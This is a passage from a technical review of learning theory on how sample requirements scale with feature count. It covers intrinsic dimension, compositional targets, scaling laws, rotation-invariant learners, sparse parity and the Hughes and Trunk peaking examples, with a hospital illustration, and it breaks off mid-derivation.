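Another family of bounds depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, measure the size of each layer by roughly the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and multiply these sizes together to get K. For networks with a given limit on K, the estimation error is at most proportional to K/√n. Widening a network does not affect this bound unless K grows, so the bound can be informative even when a network has far more weights than examples. Penalties on squared weights, which many practitioners already use, help keep K low.

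Extra features can still increase the amount of data needed. The bound assumes that each case's feature vector has length at most 1. If all features have the same variance, the typical length grows with √d, so going from 5 features to 500 means dividing every value by another factor of 10. A model that relies only on the original five then needs first-layer weights about ten times as large to make the same predictions. This raises K about tenfold, and n has to grow about a hundredfold to compensate, again in proportion to d. If the 500 features are all noisy readings of the same few quantities, the model can spread its weights over them and K need not rise.

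Norm-based bounds are still loose, sometimes extremely so. For a function with smoothness 1 on 10 features, halving the error takes 64 times the data at the minimax rate, but 2^58 times (about 3 × 10^17) under the corresponding bound from Huang and colleagues. They point out that neither half of their analysis is known to be sharp, so the larger figure reflects the limits of the proof more than the amount of data the networks need.

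### Low intrinsic dimension

The amount of data a network needs need not grow exponentially with the number of features if the data occupy only a small part of the feature space. For example, weight in pounds and weight in kilograms are two features, but every patient lies on the same line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) defines intrinsic dimension as the Minkowski dimension. If covering the data with balls of radius r takes about r^(−m) balls as r shrinks, the dimension is m. This definition also works for jagged, fractal-like sets, for which m need not be a whole number.

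Their theorem concerns a true function of smoothness s, normally distributed noise and data with Minkowski dimension below m. It considers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and a number of weights proportional to n^(m/(2s + m)). For large enough n, the network that fits the training data best has, with high probability, a squared error of at most

C × n^(−2s/(2s + m)) × (1 + log n)²

This is the minimax rate with d replaced by m, apart from the logarithm. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case. The proof of the upper bound covers the data with small cubes and builds a sub-network for each. The number of cubes depends on m rather than d because most of the feature space is empty.

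Under this theorem, a redundant feature requires little extra data, since it adds an axis but no new direction in which patients vary. An irrelevant feature that varies independently of the others raises m by one and can require as much extra data as an informative one. The number of features also affects the constant C, so even redundant features require some extra data. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do.

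Nakada and Imaizumi checked the condition on two standard image collections. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, three estimation methods gave intrinsic dimensions of 13, 29 and 37. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects with 1,024 pixels each, the estimates were 9, 26 and 28. These are far below the number of features, but may not be low enough to explain why networks learn these images so well. With s = 1, halving the error would take about 180 times the data at m = 13 and about 740,000 times at m = 37. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) raise similar doubts in *Position*. They note that real data often depart from the smooth shapes the theory favours, and that it is still unknown whether an algorithm can efficiently learn the mapping to the lower-dimensional space.

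Simulations agree with the theorem, at least qualitatively. Nakada and Imaizumi placed points on spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 and 100 inside a 128-dimensional space and trained four-layer networks on 100 to 1,000 of them. The error was lower for lower-dimensional spheres, and it fell faster with n for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. They also added noise to MNIST images and trained on 100 to 500 examples. The error fell as n^(−0.20) without noise and as n^(−0.16) with 100-dimensional noise. At those rates, halving the error would take 32 times the data without noise and 76 times with it. This slowdown is much milder than an increase of 100 in m would imply, and it wasn't perfectly steady across the noise levels in between.

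The noise was weak, which may explain the mild effect. Intrinsic dimension depends on the scale at which the data is examined. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle physics paper, illustrates this with noisy points scattered around a curve. The points look one-dimensional from far away, but at distances comparable to the noise they look two-dimensional and then three-dimensional. Neighbouring examples in a small dataset are far apart, so the dimension at large scales probably matters more than the dimension at small scales. Gene-expression data driven by a few biological processes could then behave like low-dimensional data, even though each gene's reading has its own measurement error.

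Methods other than neural networks can also adapt to low intrinsic dimension. According to Nakada and Imaizumi, nearest-neighbour averages, kernel regression and Gaussian processes achieve rates that depend on m, although the existing proofs for these methods require the data to be more regular.

### Targets built from functions of few variables

The second way to avoid this growth in data needs depends on the true function rather than the data. A function of many features may be a composition of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. For example, a disease risk might depend on a kidney score and a heart score, each calculated from three measurements. The risk then depends on six features, but no part of the calculation has more than three inputs.

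Schmidt-Hieber proves that networks can benefit from such structure. Suppose the true function is a chain of steps, and each component of step i has smoothness s_i and at most t_i inputs. If a ReLU network has suitable depth and width, has few enough non-zero weights and fits the training data almost as well as possible, its squared error is at most proportional to the largest of the terms

n^(−2s_i*/(2s_i* + t_i))

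multiplied by the number of layers and the squared logarithm of n. Here s_i* is s_i multiplied by the smoothness of every later step whose smoothness is below 1, since a rough later step makes the whole function rougher. The total number of features does not appear in the exponent, and the hardest single step determines the rate. Apart from logarithms, no method can do better in the worst case, as long as no step has more inputs than any earlier one.

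The simplest example is an additive model, where the outcome is a sum of separate functions of each feature. With s = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times the data for any d, ignoring logarithms. Methods that cannot exploit composition do much worse. If the outcome is a function of the sum of 20 features, and that function has smoothness 1, a method that adds up wavelets (localised waves of different widths) needs 2,048 times the data to halve the error.

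These rates may not help with small datasets. Schmidt-Hieber writes that deep learning is known to outperform other methods only for large samples, which could mean that its fast rates come with large constants. The theorem also requires very sparse networks. For an additive model with s = 1, the number of non-zero weights should be proportional to n^(1/3) × log n, which is about 21 for 100 patients before multiplying by an unknown constant.

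Real targets almost certainly have some kind of compositional structure. Danhofer and colleagues, who include Tomaso Poggio, a long-standing proponent of this explanation, prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, meaning that it is composed of a moderate number of functions, each with at most a small fixed number of inputs. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of simple logic gates. They also restate an earlier result that, to approximate such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer can need about ε^(−d) weights, while a deep network that mirrors the composition needs about d × ε^(−2). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network can need about 10 billion weights, while the deep one needs about 1,000.

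However, a condition that nearly every target meets cannot explain why some targets are easy to learn and others hard. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and co-workers that no efficient algorithm can learn every small logic circuit from examples. The result assumes, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The examples may contain enough information to identify the circuit, but finding it takes too much computing time. Learning becomes feasible if the training data also include the intermediate results. In the disease example, the hospital would record the kidney and heart scores along with the diagnosis.

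Schmidt-Hieber's condition is more demanding because it also requires the steps to be smooth. It is harder to check than low intrinsic dimension because a dataset contains inputs and answers but not the steps between them. The evidence is therefore indirect. One example is the success of convolutional networks, which restrict each unit to a small patch of the image. Danhofer and colleagues attribute that success to the small patches rather than to the reuse of the same weights across the image.

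### Barron's class

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron identified a class of functions that networks with one hidden layer can approximate well for any d. A function belongs to this class if it can be split into waves whose amplitudes, each multiplied by the wave's frequency, have a finite total. The squared approximation error is then inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. Estimating the d weights of each unit adds an error of about d/n per unit. With the best number of units, the sum of the two errors is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes four times the data at any d. Nakada and Imaizumi list a faster rate of about 1/n for this class.

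As the number of features grows, a function needs more derivatives to satisfy Barron's condition. The condition therefore avoids exponential growth in data needs partly by requiring smoother functions in higher dimensions.

### Intrinsic dimension and scaling exponents

The error of large neural networks often falls as a power of the number of weights or training examples. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that the data's intrinsic dimension, m, determines the exponent. A ReLU network approximates a function with flat pieces. If W weights allow about W pieces, each piece is about W^(−1/m) wide. The gap between a smooth function and a flat piece grows with the square of the width, so the squared error is proportional to W^(−4/m). The error can fall faster if the true function is unusually simple.

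Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply a similar argument to the number of examples. For a model with far more weights than examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/m), which again suggests an error proportional to n^(−4/m). When examples far outnumber weights, the gap between the error and its limit shrinks as 1/n, whatever the dimension. The argument for n^(−4/m) assumes answers without noise. For noisy answers and a function of smoothness 2, the minimax exponent is 4/(4 + m). At m = 4 this is 0.5, compared with 1 in the noise-free argument. Diagnoses and blood pressures are noisy, so the slower rate is more relevant to the hospital.

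The proposal works well in artificial tests. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured exponents were close to 4/m, with m estimated from distances between the trained networks' internal activations. They also added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs, one with 3 and the other with 6. The intrinsic dimension was roughly the sum of the two teachers' dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the 6-input teacher alone. The network appears to have learned the two parts separately, as the theory of composed functions predicts.

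Results on real data are mixed. Sharma and Kaplan's small image classifiers fitted the prediction well on CIFAR-10, but their power laws were less clear on three other image sets. Bahri and colleagues also found the relationship "less clear" on standard datasets. For GPT-type language models, the exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. These figures are consistent with 4/m as a lower bound on the exponent, but not as an estimate of it. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because their method becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions, and activations from a single passage of text gave a dimension of only about 7.

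Particle physics allows a cleaner test because physicists know the intrinsic dimension exactly. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. The amplitudes are calculated and contain almost no noise. A collision of two particles that produces f others has 3f − 4 independent variables, so f = 3 gives a dimension of 5 and a predicted exponent of at least 0.8. One type of network received an input for every pair of particles, so it had 10 inputs for these 5 dimensions. With training sets of 10 to a million examples, Bahl and colleagues found that the number of particles was enough to bound the exponents across many kinds of collision. The dimension of the activations in the last hidden layer also matched the number of independent variables.

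Several other recent papers use the formula to infer the dimension from the exponent, which does not test the theory. The model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) has a data exponent of about 0.54, so its dimension would be about 7 if the constant is 4. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a constant of 2 and obtains 26.3 from the same language-model exponent that gave Sharma and Kaplan 53. A later set of language-model experiments, in which model size and data were better balanced, gives only about 5.7. The inferred dimension depends heavily on the formula and on how the models were trained.

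A measured dimension can also be meaningless. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Intrinsic dimension is undefined for this task, but the usual estimators still return a plausible number when the data are slightly perturbed. The fitted exponent is stable for any one modulus but changes by about half across moduli, and the dimension-based theory does not explain this change.

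For language, there is now a rival explanation that does not involve intrinsic dimension. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between two tokens (words or parts of words) falls as the distance between them to the power −b. The remaining benefit of reading further back falls as the context length to the power −g. A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. The usable context therefore grows as the number of training tokens to the power 1/(2b), and the avoidable part of the error falls with exponent g/(2b). This prediction closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, with no constants adjusted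 to fit them. Cagnetta and colleagues state that no earlier theory had predicted such exponents quantitatively for modern language models.

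## How training algorithms cope with irrelevant inputs

How much data a model needs also depends on the training algorithm, especially when only k of the d features matter and the algorithm has to identify them.

In principle, finding the relevant inputs can take very few examples. Suppose one of a hospital's 500 measurements matches the diagnosis in every patient and the other 499 are coin tosses. A coin toss matches n diagnoses in a row with probability 1/2^n, so after 16 patients the chance that any of the 499 still matches all of them is below 1%. With 500,000 measurements, a thousand times as many, 26 patients are enough, because the number of patients needed grows with the logarithm of the number of measurements. Some training algorithms achieve this logarithmic growth, but for others, including the textbook way of training a neural network, the number of examples needed can grow in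 proportion to the number of inputs or faster.

### A penalty on absolute weights

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved results on both sides of this divide. The favourable one concerns logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Ng's algorithm limits the sum of the absolute weights to B. It tries B = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and keeps the value that does best on held-out examples. Suppose some good model uses only k of the features. With high probability, the fitted model's error is within ε of that model's error if n is at least

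log d × (a polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the good model's weights)

The proof counts how many noticeably different models the algorithm can choose from. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, averaging about B²/ε² simple terms can approximate any allowed weighted sum to within ε. Each term is a feature, a feature with its sign flipped, or zero, which makes 2d + 1 options, so there are at most about (2d + 1)^(B²/ε²) different models. The chance that a given model does much better on the training data than it would on new data falls exponentially with n, so n only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that count. Going from 5 features to 500 multiplies log(2d + 1) by 2.9.

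If the algorithm instead limits the squared weights, as ridge regression does, a similar bound on the number of examples depends on the Euclidean length of the feature vector. That length can reach √d, which turns B²/ε² into d × B²/ε². The bound then grows slightly faster than d.

As with the VC bounds, the constants are too large for practical use, but Ng's simulations agree with the rate of growth. He trained on 100 examples with up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. With the penalty on absolute weights, the error stayed low even with 1,000 features. With the penalty on squared weights, it rapidly approached 50%, the error of random guessing. The results were similar when three features were relevant, and when each feature was half as relevant as the one before it.

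### Why rotation-invariant learners need more data

A rotation replaces the features with mixtures of them while preserving all distances between patients. For example, rotating height and weight by 45 degrees gives their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating the training inputs and the new case in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Such a learner treats "weight" and "weight plus height" as equally plausible explanations of a disease, so it cannot use the fact that somebody chose to measure weight.

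Ng's second theorem concerns problems with d features in which the answer is "yes" exactly when the first feature exceeds some threshold. For every rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem of this kind on which it needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to bring its error down to ε. A good feature-selection method needs on the order of log d examples.

By the VC lower bound, any learning method needs about d/ε examples to reach error ε on some linear classification problem with d features. That problem can be rotated until the direction across the boundary lies along the first axis, so that only the first feature matters. A rotation-invariant learner makes exactly the same errors on the rotated problem as on the original, so it still needs about d/ε examples.

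Ng's list of rotation-invariant methods includes logistic regression with no penalty or a penalty on squared weights, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by gradient descent. Methods that first reduce the data to its principal components (the directions of greatest variance) are also rotation-invariant, unless they rescale each feature beforehand. Decision trees that split on one feature at a time, naive Bayes, and most feature-selection methods are not rotation-invariant.

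The good record of support vector machines in very high dimensions is consistent with the theorem. Their performance depends on the gap between the two classes relative to the overall spread of the data. Ng explains that irrelevant features increase the spread without changing the gap.

### When a neural network is rotation-invariant

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, give exact conditions. A network is rotation-invariant if

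- every input feeds every unit of the first layer;
- the first-layer weights start at zero, or at random values with no preferred direction, such as independent normal draws of equal variance;
- gradient descent updates those weights;
- the updates of all later weights depend on the inputs only through the first layer's weighted sums.

Rotating the data and the starting weights together does not change the weighted sums in the first layer. The gradient for each first-layer unit is the input vector multiplied by a number that depends only on those sums, so the gradient rotates along with the data. After every training step, the weights are therefore a rotated copy of what they would have been, and the predictions are identical. Because the rotated starting weights were just as likely as the original ones, rotating the data alone makes no difference on average.

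A designer can break each of these conditions. *Sparse-Input Neural Networks* (2017) groups the first-layer weights and applies a penalty that can set whole groups to zero, which removes the corresponding features from the network. A per-feature embedding passes each input through its own small set of weights before combining it with the others, so the first layer is no longer fully connected. Convolutional layers are not fully connected either, and a rotation that mixed distant pixels would destroy the image patches they use.

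Many popular optimisers also break rotation invariance, because they adjust the step size for each weight separately. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) studies Adam, one of the most widely used, on a classification problem with two features. On the original data, Adam learned a curved boundary closer to the ideal one than gradient descent's straight line. After a 45-degree rotation, Adam learned the same straight line as gradient descent.

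### Sparse targets and noise

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid also give an example in which the difference is extreme. The inputs are the rows of a d × d table of +1s and −1s in which all rows are at right angles to each other, and the answer is one of the features. After n examples, the expected squared error of any network that meets the four conditions is at least 1 − n/(d − 1). Always answering zero would give an error of 1. Training moves the first-layer weights only along the rows already seen, and a new row is at right angles to all of those, so the training does not help the network predict the new row's answer.

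A "spindly" network computes a weighted sum of its inputs in which each weight w is the square of a trainable number u. On the same kind of problem, its error is about (log d)/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With 1,024 features and 500 examples, that is about 0.014, compared with at least 0.51 for the fully connected network. Gradient descent on u changes w at a rate proportional to w, so weights that have begun to grow then grow faster, while the others stay near zero. This favours solutions with few large weights, even without a penalty.

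The bound for fully connected networks says nothing once n reaches d. Without noise, ordinary linear regression then finds the right feature exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that noise restores the gap. The answer is one feature plus noise of variance σ², and the inputs have no preferred direction. Beyond the noise itself, every rotation-invariant learner has an expected error of at least

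(1 − 1/d) × σ²/(σ² + n/d)

With d features, n examples and noise variance σ², the lowest average error a rotation-invariant learner can reach is close to σ² × d/n when n is large, which is the usual estimation error of linear regression. Learners that are not rotation-invariant can reduce the error to about σ² × (log d)/n. For example, with 1,024 features, a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples per feature, no rotation-invariant learner can have an average error below 0.0099. A simple alternative that takes larger steps for larger weights has an error below about 0.0012 with 99% probability.

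The proof randomly rotates the problem before the learner sees it. This doesn't affect how well a rotation-invariant learner does, so it can do no better than the best possible learner for a target whose direction is completely unknown. That best learner is nearly the same as well-tuned ridge regression.

The point at which training stops also matters. All the algorithms in the comparison minimise the same training error and end at the same noisy solution, but their weights follow different paths to it. The spindly network passes very close to the true sparse weights before it starts to fit the noise, so stopping early gives an excellent model. Gradient descent on ordinary weights learns signal and noise at the same rate. Adagrad, an optimiser related to Adam, curves away from the sparse solution and fits the noise first, so breaking rotation invariance, though necessary for logarithmic growth,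 does not guarantee it.

Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small photos of clothing. A fully connected network and one with spindly input connections both reached 85% accuracy. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding noise pixels, the spindly network stayed at 85%, while the fully connected one dropped to 71% and gave the noise pixels almost as much weight as the real ones.

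### Finding one useful direction

A rotation-invariant network needs at least about d examples in these problems, and may need many more. The number depends on feature learning, in which training turns the first-layer weights towards the useful directions. If a very wide network's weights barely move during training, it behaves like linear regression on fixed features and does not learn features in this sense.

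In the simplest model, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the answer is f(z) plus noise, where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. If only one input matters, z is that input. The correlation between z and the weighted sum that the network currently computes is m. The expected loss is a constant minus a series of powers of m, and the lowest power that appears is called the information exponent. The exponent is 1 if f(z) is correlated with z, 2 if f(z) is correlated with z² but not with z, and so on.

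*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) derives how many examples one-pass gradient descent, which uses each example once, needs. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Example of f(z) | Examples needed | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z or z³ | d | 100 | 1,000 |
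| 2 | z² | d log d | 460 | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

For an exponent p of 3 or more, the number of samples needed is d^(p − 1), where d is the number of input features. Adding irrelevant features raises d without changing f, so when p = 3, a model with ten times as many features needs about a hundred times as much data.

Training is hardest at the start, because a random direction in d dimensions has a correlation m of only about 1/√d with the right one, and the slope of the loss there is proportional to m^(p − 1). For p = 1 the slope does not depend on d. For p = 3 it is about 1/d, and noise in individual examples also forces the algorithm to take small steps. Once m is well above zero, every target is easy to learn. In simulations with 3,000 features, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, nearly all of them in the search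 for the right direction. When they started at m = 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for both.

The high exponents depend on exact cancellation. The targets z³ and z³ − 3z look similar, but subtracting 3z removes the part of z³ that is correlated with z. Sigmoid curves, the usual shape for a risk that rises with some score, have an exponent of 1.

### Using the data more than once

Networks trained on small datasets normally go over the same examples many times, which can reduce how much data they need. Bruna and Hsu (2025) explain how in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. The first step on an example shifts the weights by an amount proportional to its answer, y. When the algorithm returns to that example, the network's weighted sum for it already contains y. The activation function is non-linear, so the second gradient depends on y non-linearly, as if someone had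 transformed the answers before training.

Transforming the answers can reduce the exponent. For y = z³ − 3z, the answers are uncorrelated with z and z², but their squares are strongly correlated with z², so the exponent falls from 3 to 2. The lowest exponent any transformation can achieve is called the generative exponent, g. When g is 2 or more, the standard kinds of efficient algorithm need about d^(g/2) examples, which is d when g = 2. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that some targets that are hard for one-pass training become learnable in two steps on the same large batch.

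Transforming the answers does not help when they are yes or no, because any transformation of two values only relabels them and cannot create a new correlation. The two exponents are therefore the same for the hospital's diagnoses.

### Several directions at once

A disease may depend on several weighted sums of the measurements. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to this case, but its results are for specialised algorithms. Until recently, the general guarantees for ordinary networks required about d² examples.

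Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced this to roughly d examples and d² computing time for a two-layer network and a polynomial target. Their procedure trains the first layer, then the second. If training of the first layer stops too soon, sampling noise obscures the useful directions, and if it goes on too long, all the units line up with the strongest direction and lose the others. The theorem does not cover targets with a staircase structure, in which some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) obtains the same growth with d in a simplified model of layer-by-layer training, for bounded targets with an information exponent of at most 2.

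Even when the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, the number needed per feature can be large. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculated this threshold for gradient descent that uses all the data at every step. For the noise-free target z² and a network with a single hidden unit, it is about 6.0 examples per feature, compared with 0.5 for the best efficient algorithm. With 500 features, that is about 3,000 examples compared with 250. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 features matched the prediction well, but the link between the calculated threshold and long training runs is still a conjecture.

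Learning is also slow just above the threshold. In a run with 17.5 examples per feature, the training error fell first while the error on new cases did not change. The network learned the right direction and generalised only much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It complicates the advice to stop training early, since a network can look badly overfitted shortly before it learns the useful feature.

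### Sparse parity

The hardest standard test is sparse parity, in which no relevant feature is useful without all the other relevant ones. An example is a light controlled by k of d switches, where flipping any of the k changes the light from on to off or back. If all combinations of switch positions are equally likely, someone who has identified k − 1 of the relevant switches still cannot use their positions to predict the light better than chance.

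About k log d examples are enough to identify the k relevant switches among d by searching through every possible set of k. With 50 switches and k = 3, there are 19,600 sets to try. The number of sets grows roughly as d^k, and researchers believe that no algorithm that tolerates noise can be much faster than trying them all.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) express this as a trade-off for neural networks in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*. If the gradients contain some error, training fails unless the product of the numbers of parameters, training steps and examples exceeds about half the number of possible sets of relevant inputs, multiplied by the desired probability of success. A larger network, longer training or more attempts can therefore make up for a shortage of data.

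Width helps because each hidden unit is another chance to connect to the right inputs. Edelman and colleagues start every unit with connections to only s randomly chosen inputs. A unit that includes all k relevant switches is then connected to far fewer irrelevant ones, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a unit. For s well above k, their theorem requires a width proportional to (d/s)^k and a number of examples proportional to d² × (s/k)^(k − 1). With 100 switches and k = 3, reducing s from 100 to 10 increases the width a thousandfold but cuts the data a hundredfold. With s = k − 1, the data requirement hardly grows with d, but the width grows as d^(k − 1). Starting with few connections also breaks rotation invariance, since it singles out the original features.

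Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples in experiments with 50 training runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Using wide networks with few initial connections also helped on 16 real tabular datasets, where they sometimes beat tuned random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Even for k = 2, learning features greatly reduces the number of examples needed. In *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, Telgarsky (2022) reports that methods with fixed features need about d²/ε examples to reach an error of ε, while networks that learn features can reach it with about d/ε. Telgarsky's proof of the lower figure requires an astronomically wide network. Bruna and Hsu cite a 2023 proof by Glasgow that ordinary training of a two-layer network also succeeds with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

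### Correlated features and uneven data

Inputs that affect an outcome only through parity can become individually informative when they are unbalanced. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two independent markers is present. If each marker is present in half of all patients, neither helps predict the disease on its own. If each is present in 30%, then 70% of patients with the first marker are ill, compared with 30% of those without it, and the same holds for the second, so testing one marker at a time can detect either. Few real measurements are balanced well enough to hide a combination completely, so sparse parity is best treated as a limiting case.

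Correlation between features matters more, and most of the theory above assumes there is none. Ng's guarantee for the penalty on absolute weights holds for correlated features, but it ensures only that the learner matches the best model that uses few of them. When many genes are noisy measurements of the same process, a learner that spreads its weights over them has the advantage. Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the penalty on absolute weights can give poor results when features are highly correlated or greatly outnumber the examples. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to counter this.

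Rotation-invariant learners can also benefit when features are correlated or differ in variance. The lower bounds on how much data these learners need assume either inputs with no preferred direction or a worst case. Warmuth and colleagues give a counterexample in which the relevant feature varies twice as much as every other. A learner that follows the direction of greatest variance is rotation-invariant and finds the target immediately. A network trained on gene activity may benefit in the same way if the disease is tied to the processes that cause most of the variation between patients, but not if it depends on one gene that varies little.

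How much of the gap remains in such data is unsettled. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the lower bound to yes/no answers and logistic loss. In its experiments, the gap persisted when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, but this has not been proved. The theory of information exponents has similar limits. Bruna and Hsu report that results for exponents up to 2 still hold under small departures from the normal distribution. Methods that don't assume a near-normal distribution can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, although one refinement replaces d in the exponent with the number of relevant directions. Experiments that rotate the features of real tables test more directly whether rotation invariance matters in practice.

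## Simulations of the best number of features

A real dataset is a single sample from an unknown distribution. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution, so a computer can draw thousands of training sets of any size and test each fitted model on any number of new cases. Averaging the results gives the generalisation error for each combination of n and d. Most of this work concerns peaking, in which accuracy rises and then falls as d grows.

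### Hughes's average over all problems

The best-known early account of peaking, Hughes's *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* (1968), is an exact calculation. Hughes wanted a result that did not depend on any particular distribution. Measurements have finite precision, so any set of them puts a patient into one of a finite number of cells, K, which Hughes called the measurement complexity. Five yes/no features, for example, give 32 cells.

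Hughes's classifier counts the ill and healthy training examples in each cell and predicts whichever class is more common there. Its accuracy depends on how likely ill and healthy patients are to fall in each cell. Hughes treated every possible set of these probabilities as equally likely and averaged the accuracy over all of them.

With unlimited data and equally common classes, the average accuracy is (3K − 2)/(4K − 2), where K is the number of cells. This is 50% for one cell, 66.7% for two and 73.3% for eight, and it approaches 75% as K grows. With a finite training set, accuracy peaks at a small number of cells.

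| Training examples (n) | Best number of cells (K) | Average error at that K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 34.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 32.1% |
| 100 | 8 | 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 26.1% |

On these figures, a hospital with 100 patients should use three yes/no features, and one with 1,000 patients should use four or five. But being slightly off the best number barely lowers accuracy. Hughes had 315 aerial photographs of industrial and residential areas, each with one measurement that could take 32 levels. The best number of levels for that many photographs was 18, which gave an average accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 72.3% for 32 levels.

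In Hughes's curves, when one class was more common than the other, a classifier with many cells did worse than always predicting the more common class. In a 1969 comment, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Abend and Harley traced this to the way Hughes estimated the cell probabilities. If r out of m ill patients fell in a cell, he estimated that cell's probability for ill patients as r/m. Under his own assumptions the best estimate is (r + 1)/(m + K), and with it the classifier never does worse on average than predicting the more common class. For equally common classes the two estimates lead to the same predictions, so the correction left the peaks in the table unchanged.

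Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, raised the more serious objection that the problems Hughes averaged at one value of K are inconsistent with those he averaged at another. With one yes/no feature, Hughes's assumption makes every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 equally likely. With two features there are four cells, and the probability of "yes" on the first feature is the sum of two cell probabilities. Such sums tend to lie near one half, for both ill and healthy patients. An ideal classifier using only the first feature would therefore average 66.7% accuracy in the one-feature problems, 62.9% in the two-feature problems and about 55% in the five-feature problems. Hughes's assumption thus implies that recording more features makes the first one less informative, which cannot happen with a real measurement.

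If the problems are consistent, adding features need not raise the average error. Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, proved that it never does when the learner uses the best rule for the set of problems, because any rule for d features is still available with d + 1. In one of his examples, the features are independent yes/no measurements and the learner has one training example from each class. Going from two features to three raises the average error from 33.3% to 37.0% if the learner uses raw frequencies, but lowers it from 27.8% to 23.1% if the learner adds one to each count, as in the correction to Hughes. Duin concluded that peaking of the average comes from bad features and bad estimators.

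The average can fall steadily while the error on an individual problem still peaks. Suppose one yes/no feature determines the diagnosis exactly and all the others are coin tosses. With 50 ill and 50 healthy training examples, the cell-counting classifier makes mistakes only when a new patient falls in an empty cell. A formula of Duin's gives an expected error of

½ × (1 − 2/K)^50

which is zero with one feature, 2% with five and 45% with ten.

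Duin complains on the blog 37steps that many researchers still call peaking "Hughes' phenomenon" although Hughes's model does not apply to real problems. He also shows that peaking does occur in real data, using a set of 208 sonar measurements from two classes. He trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 10 examples per class and averaged the error over 50 random splits. The error was lowest at about 15 features and rose as more were added.

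### Trunk's shrinking differences

*A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) gives an example of peaking that avoids the trouble with Hughes's model, because it concerns one fixed problem. The example has two equally common classes, and its features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Feature i has mean 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, so every feature is informative, but less so than the one before.

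If the means are known, the ideal classifier multiplies each feature by its mean in the first class, adds up the results and predicts the first class when the total is positive. For a case from that class, the total has mean H and variance H, where

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

The error is therefore Φ(−√H), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As d increases, the error goes to zero because H grows without limit, though only about as fast as the logarithm of d.

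Now suppose the learner has to estimate the means. The classes are mirror images, so it can reverse the signs of all cases from the second class and use all n examples to estimate one set of means. Each estimate has a variance of 1/n. The mean of the total is still H, but its variance is now H × (1 + 1/n) + d/n, and the error is approximately

Φ(−H/√(H × (1 + 1/n) + d/n))

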